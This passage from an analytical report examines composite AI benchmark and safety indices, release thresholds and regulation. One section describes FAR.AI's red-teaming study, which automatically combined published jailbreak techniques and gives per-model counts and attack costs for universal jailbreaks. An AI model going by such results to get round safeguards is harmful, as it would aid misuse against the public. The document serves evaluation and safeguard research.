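No cut-off on the mean can accept and reject the same models as the gate. P has a lower mean than Q, but P fails the gate and Q passes. Requiring a mean below 5% would let both through. To guarantee that no hazard reaches 5%, the developer would have to require a mean below 1%, because a model with 5% on one hazard and zero on the others has a mean of exactly 1%. That rule would reject a model with 1.1% on every hazard, even though 1.1% is well below the gate's 5% limit.

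P would still be slightly better if people ran into the five hazards equally often by accident and the harms were equal. But if a share s of the dangerous attempts come from attackers who aim at the weakest hazard, P's overall failure rate is

4.8(1 − s) + 20s = 4.8 + 15.2s

while Q's stays at 4.9. P becomes the worse model once s exceeds 0.7%, or about one attempt in 150.

A gate can reject a model whose true failure rates are all within the limit, because any component can fail by chance. With a 5% limit and 300 independent trials per hazard, a model with a true failure rate of 3% on every hazard has an 18% chance of failing a five-hazard gate and a 55% chance of failing a twenty-hazard gate. Q, whose true rates are just under the limit, would pass the five-hazard gate only about 3% of the time. A gate can also pass a model whose true rates are too high. To be 95% confident that a true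 rate is below 5%, a developer can accept no more than 8 failures in 300, or 2.7%. Larger tests reduce both problems, and averaging the components is not a substitute for larger tests.

### Tracking progress

Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. That comparison is valid only if a point represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale, and Lewis disputes that it does.

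The results on a single test provide a partial check. In the data behind the index, which Epoch AI publishes, the best score on OTIS Mock AIME, the set of competition maths problems, rose from 1% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 7% for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and then to 73% for OpenAI's o1 that December. If ability had kept improving at its earlier pace, the December score would have been about 21% on the logistic curve and 11% on a straight line, so the acceleration on this test doesn't depend on which curve is used. But o1 was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which especially suits maths problems.

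The finding is good enough for an agency deciding how often to renew its tests. The agency needs to know that a hard test may now last months, and the maths scores show this whether or not the scale has equal steps. A forecaster can also use the recent rate to estimate when models will reach a given score on a particular benchmark, as long as the estimate stays within the range of current data.

It is much weaker evidence for a minister who wants to know whether AI's effect on the economy is now growing twice as fast. To use it that way, someone would have to show that index points track economic value equally well at both ends of the scale.

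### Choosing a model

A general index can mislead a buyer who needs a model for a particular job, because two models with almost the same index score can differ widely on one test, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B did. Epoch AI plots 90% intervals around the test scores its index predicts, but warns that these intervals are for the expected score at each index value, so an individual model's score may well fall outside them.

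Artificial Analysis now publishes six indices for particular fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability appears in a field's work, using a list of activities like the one in O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. The weights differ greatly from those of the general index:

| What the component tests | Intelligence Index | Legal | Strategy & Ops | Engineering |
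|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office projects | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Tasks in business software | 5% | 5% | 35% | – |
| Long documents | 5% | 10% | 5% | – |
| Knowledge | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Avoiding invented answers | 5% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Hard academic questions | 10% | 15% | – | 20% |
| Coding | 25% | – | – | 15% |
| Science | 25% | – | – | 20% |

Coding and science make up half of the Intelligence Index but have no weight in the legal index. If model A beats model B by 10 points in coding and science but trails by 5 on everything else, and does equally well in every field of knowledge, A leads by 2.5 points on the general index and trails by 5 on the legal one. In engineering, they are almost level.

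The new weights are an improvement for a law firm, but most of the component tests also appear in the general index. Mainly the weights and the knowledge questions are specific to the profession. Some of the weights are also debatable. The engineering index gives no weight to avoiding invented answers, though an engineer who relied on an invented load limit could do a lot of damage.

Banks have an even more specific need. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes a system developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities and then into 38 areas of banking, such as regulation and customer management. It covers 288 models. Each benchmark's weight is

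discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the top ten recent models score, coverage is the share of recent models with a result, and recency is higher when the newest models have been tested. The system then compares models in pairs and calculates an Elo-style rating for each activity.

Hudson tried four versions of the weights, including equal ones, in four areas of banking. The rankings correlated above 0.90 on average, though one model in the top ten for IT management moved four places when only discrimination counted. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the weights, but the comparison did not test the choice of benchmarks or the way the system assigns them to activities, since all four versions shared those.

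Coverage is a more serious problem. Only 24 of the 41 activities have any public benchmark, and those without one include negotiating and coaching. The formula also gives little weight to specialist tests because few developers report them. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with discrimination of 0.9, coverage of 0.2 and recency of 0.3 has a weight of only 0.054. A good test of compliance with banking law could easily get a weight that low, even though a bank would care about it more than about most popular tests.

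The bank can tolerate this because its system only produces a shortlist. Testing every new model internally would require security reviews, contracts and computing time. Hudson therefore recommends using the scores to narrow the field and then choosing with a test written for the job. Shortlisting an unsuitable model adds one trial. Buyers are less likely to notice when a suitable model is left out, so a careful buyer would also occasionally try a model from further down the list.

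### Releasing a model

Developers' release rules mostly avoid averaging across hazards. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and therefore needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for different dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. With separate thresholds, a model's weakness in biology can't cancel out its ability to break into computers. Someone still has to combine several tests into one judgement within each domain, but those tests all concern the same danger.

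Safeguards need a comparable measure, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether they work or to compare them across models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, proposed measuring safeguards against misuse more broadly by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

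FAR.AI collected more than 60 published jailbreaking techniques and combined them automatically. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

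The last two figures are lower bounds, because the search never succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a jailbreak of Grok that worked in every domain cost $58, while one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. A company that runs a power grid should use the $24 figure, because a hacker doesn't need a jailbreak that also unlocks biology.

The same reasoning applies across companies. An attacker refused by one model can try the next, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest model within reach, and the average cost across all four would be meaningless. Even while Grok is so easy to break, another company's safeguards still matter if its model can do things Grok can't. The most capable models therefore need strong safeguards whatever their rivals do.

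FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Every defence it requires is already in use at some developer, so a model that fails lacks a defence that a competitor has. The standard is a floor rule, and FAR.AI insists that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. It leaves out more elaborate attacks that adapt to a model's replies. The attack costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools, and the tests didn't measure whether the answers would have helped a real attacker. A release decision therefore needs a measure of dangerous ability as well as the attack costs.

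### Regulation and audit

The EU's AI Act uses a single measure, training compute, rather than a composite score to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can designate other models after considering criteria that include benchmark results, but the Act gives no formula for combining the criteria.

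Developers of these models must test them and reduce the risks. The accompanying Code of Practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR (2025) drafted an example safety framework for developers, based mainly on the Code. Under it, a developer identifies each risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. The EU has expertise in composites, since the Commission's Joint Research Centre helped write the standard handbook on them.

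Emmerson and colleagues built their index around the Code's four risks. It includes a total, but they say it isn't meant to certify that a model is safe or complies with the law. Their website also lets users adjust the total for a model's capability:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Intelligence Index, and the user chooses w. The formula doesn't match the way harm arises. With w at one half, a model that never misbehaves (s = 100) and has a capability of 60 scores 63. A model that misbehaves fairly often (s = 60) and has a capability of 10 scores 73, so it ranks as safer. But if harm requires both a tendency to misbehave and the ability to do damage, the first model would do none. The adjustment makes sense only as a margin for dangers the safety tests missed, and an index of office work, coding and science is a rough guide to those.

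American proposals in 2026 also rely on separate requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require model cards, risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The summary of the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) mentions no combined score. An earlier draft of the package covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

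WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". One sufficiently serious danger would be enough to justify a restriction, however well the company did on everything else.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, praises it for setting one goal, adequately mitigating catastrophic risk, without writing a testing method into law. The government would license competing verifiers to check developers. This avoids locking in an outdated index, but two verifiers could use different tests and disagree, and a developer might hire the more lenient one. Fathom responds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work doesn't hold up. That may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, so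 regulators would probably still want to require some tests of every verifier.

None of this was law by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was waiting in September for a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped to get in November. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced another proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

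A composite score could help a regulator decide whom to inspect first. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change them, and staff then examine some of the high-scoring ones. It also audits a random sample to check the formula and catch problems the score misses. An AI regulator could do the same with developers, as long as a low score never exempted a developer from inspection.

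### Conditions for an informative score

Seven conditions make a composite more likely to help, and each guards against a particular failure:

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The maker states which decision the score is for | People use a capability ranking to judge safety |
| Someone checks the score against outcomes outside the index | The tests agree with one another but don't predict useful work or harm |
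| The maker publishes the profile and the uncertainty | The total hides a bad result, or readers mistake noise for a lead |
| The ranking survives other reasonable weights | The maker's preferences pick the winner |
| A severe hazard can fail a model by itself | Good results elsewhere make up for a dangerous one |
| The maker keeps tests private and renews them | Models do well by remembering the answers |
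| Little depends on the number alone | Developers work on the score at the expense of the product |

Readers may use a composite score for something other than its stated purpose. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. The participants were volunteers rating their own understanding, so actual understanding may be lower.

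Checking the score against outside outcomes is probably the hardest condition to meet. Held-out benchmarks are a start, but they share many of the weaknesses of the tests in the index. A bank with a shortlist of models could later check whether the scores had predicted each model's performance in the bank's own trials, much as Dawes did with diagnoses and grades.

A published profile can consist of just two numbers. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and lists, next to each score, how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would top the ranking, but readers would see from the second number that it refused harmless requests too.

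Readers can calculate whether a lead in the composite score would hold under different weights. Moving 10% of the total weight from one test to another changes the lead by a tenth of the difference between the leads on those two tests. That shift can erase a one-point lead if the leads on the two tests differ by 10 points, which is common, but erasing a seven-point lead would take a difference of 70 points.

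### Two indices against the conditions

The Intelligence Index meets most of the conditions for use in making a shortlist. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, publishes results for each one, keeps most of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, and renews the tests often. Claude Fable 5.2's seven-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 should survive most changes to the weights, although the one-point gaps lower down may not. Some outside evidence also supports the index, since Lin and Lin found that the tests in an older version ranked models in much the same order as other benchmarks did. A buyer still has to find out how well a model does the buyer's own work, because agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that.

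The index sets almost no minimum scores that a model must meet on individual tests. Buyers can shortlist capable models without such minimums, but a release decision needs them, so the index can't support one. Its main weakness for buyers is that companies advertise their rank, which gives them a reason to push up their scores. Buyers can largely protect themselves by testing the shortlisted models rather than simply buying the top-ranked one.

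The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index does worse. The Center publishes all six components, which is the index's best feature, and some of the comparisons hold under almost any weighting. Claude Opus 4.7 beats Mistral Large 3 unless the test of harm in text adventures gets about 97% of the weight. But Grok 4.3 would overtake GPT-5.5 if the virology test counted for 26% of the total instead of 17%, and a reader worried about pandemics could easily want to give it that much weight.

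The Risk Index also has no floor rule, so Grok came third despite its weakness against attacks. Some of the index's tests are old and public, including Machiavelli, which appeared in 2023. The closest it has to an outside check is its loose agreement with the other three safety composites. The index can separate models that are far apart and point readers to the component results. A developer deciding on a release, or a hospital choosing between two models with similar scores, should use those component results directly and set a limit for each one that matters.
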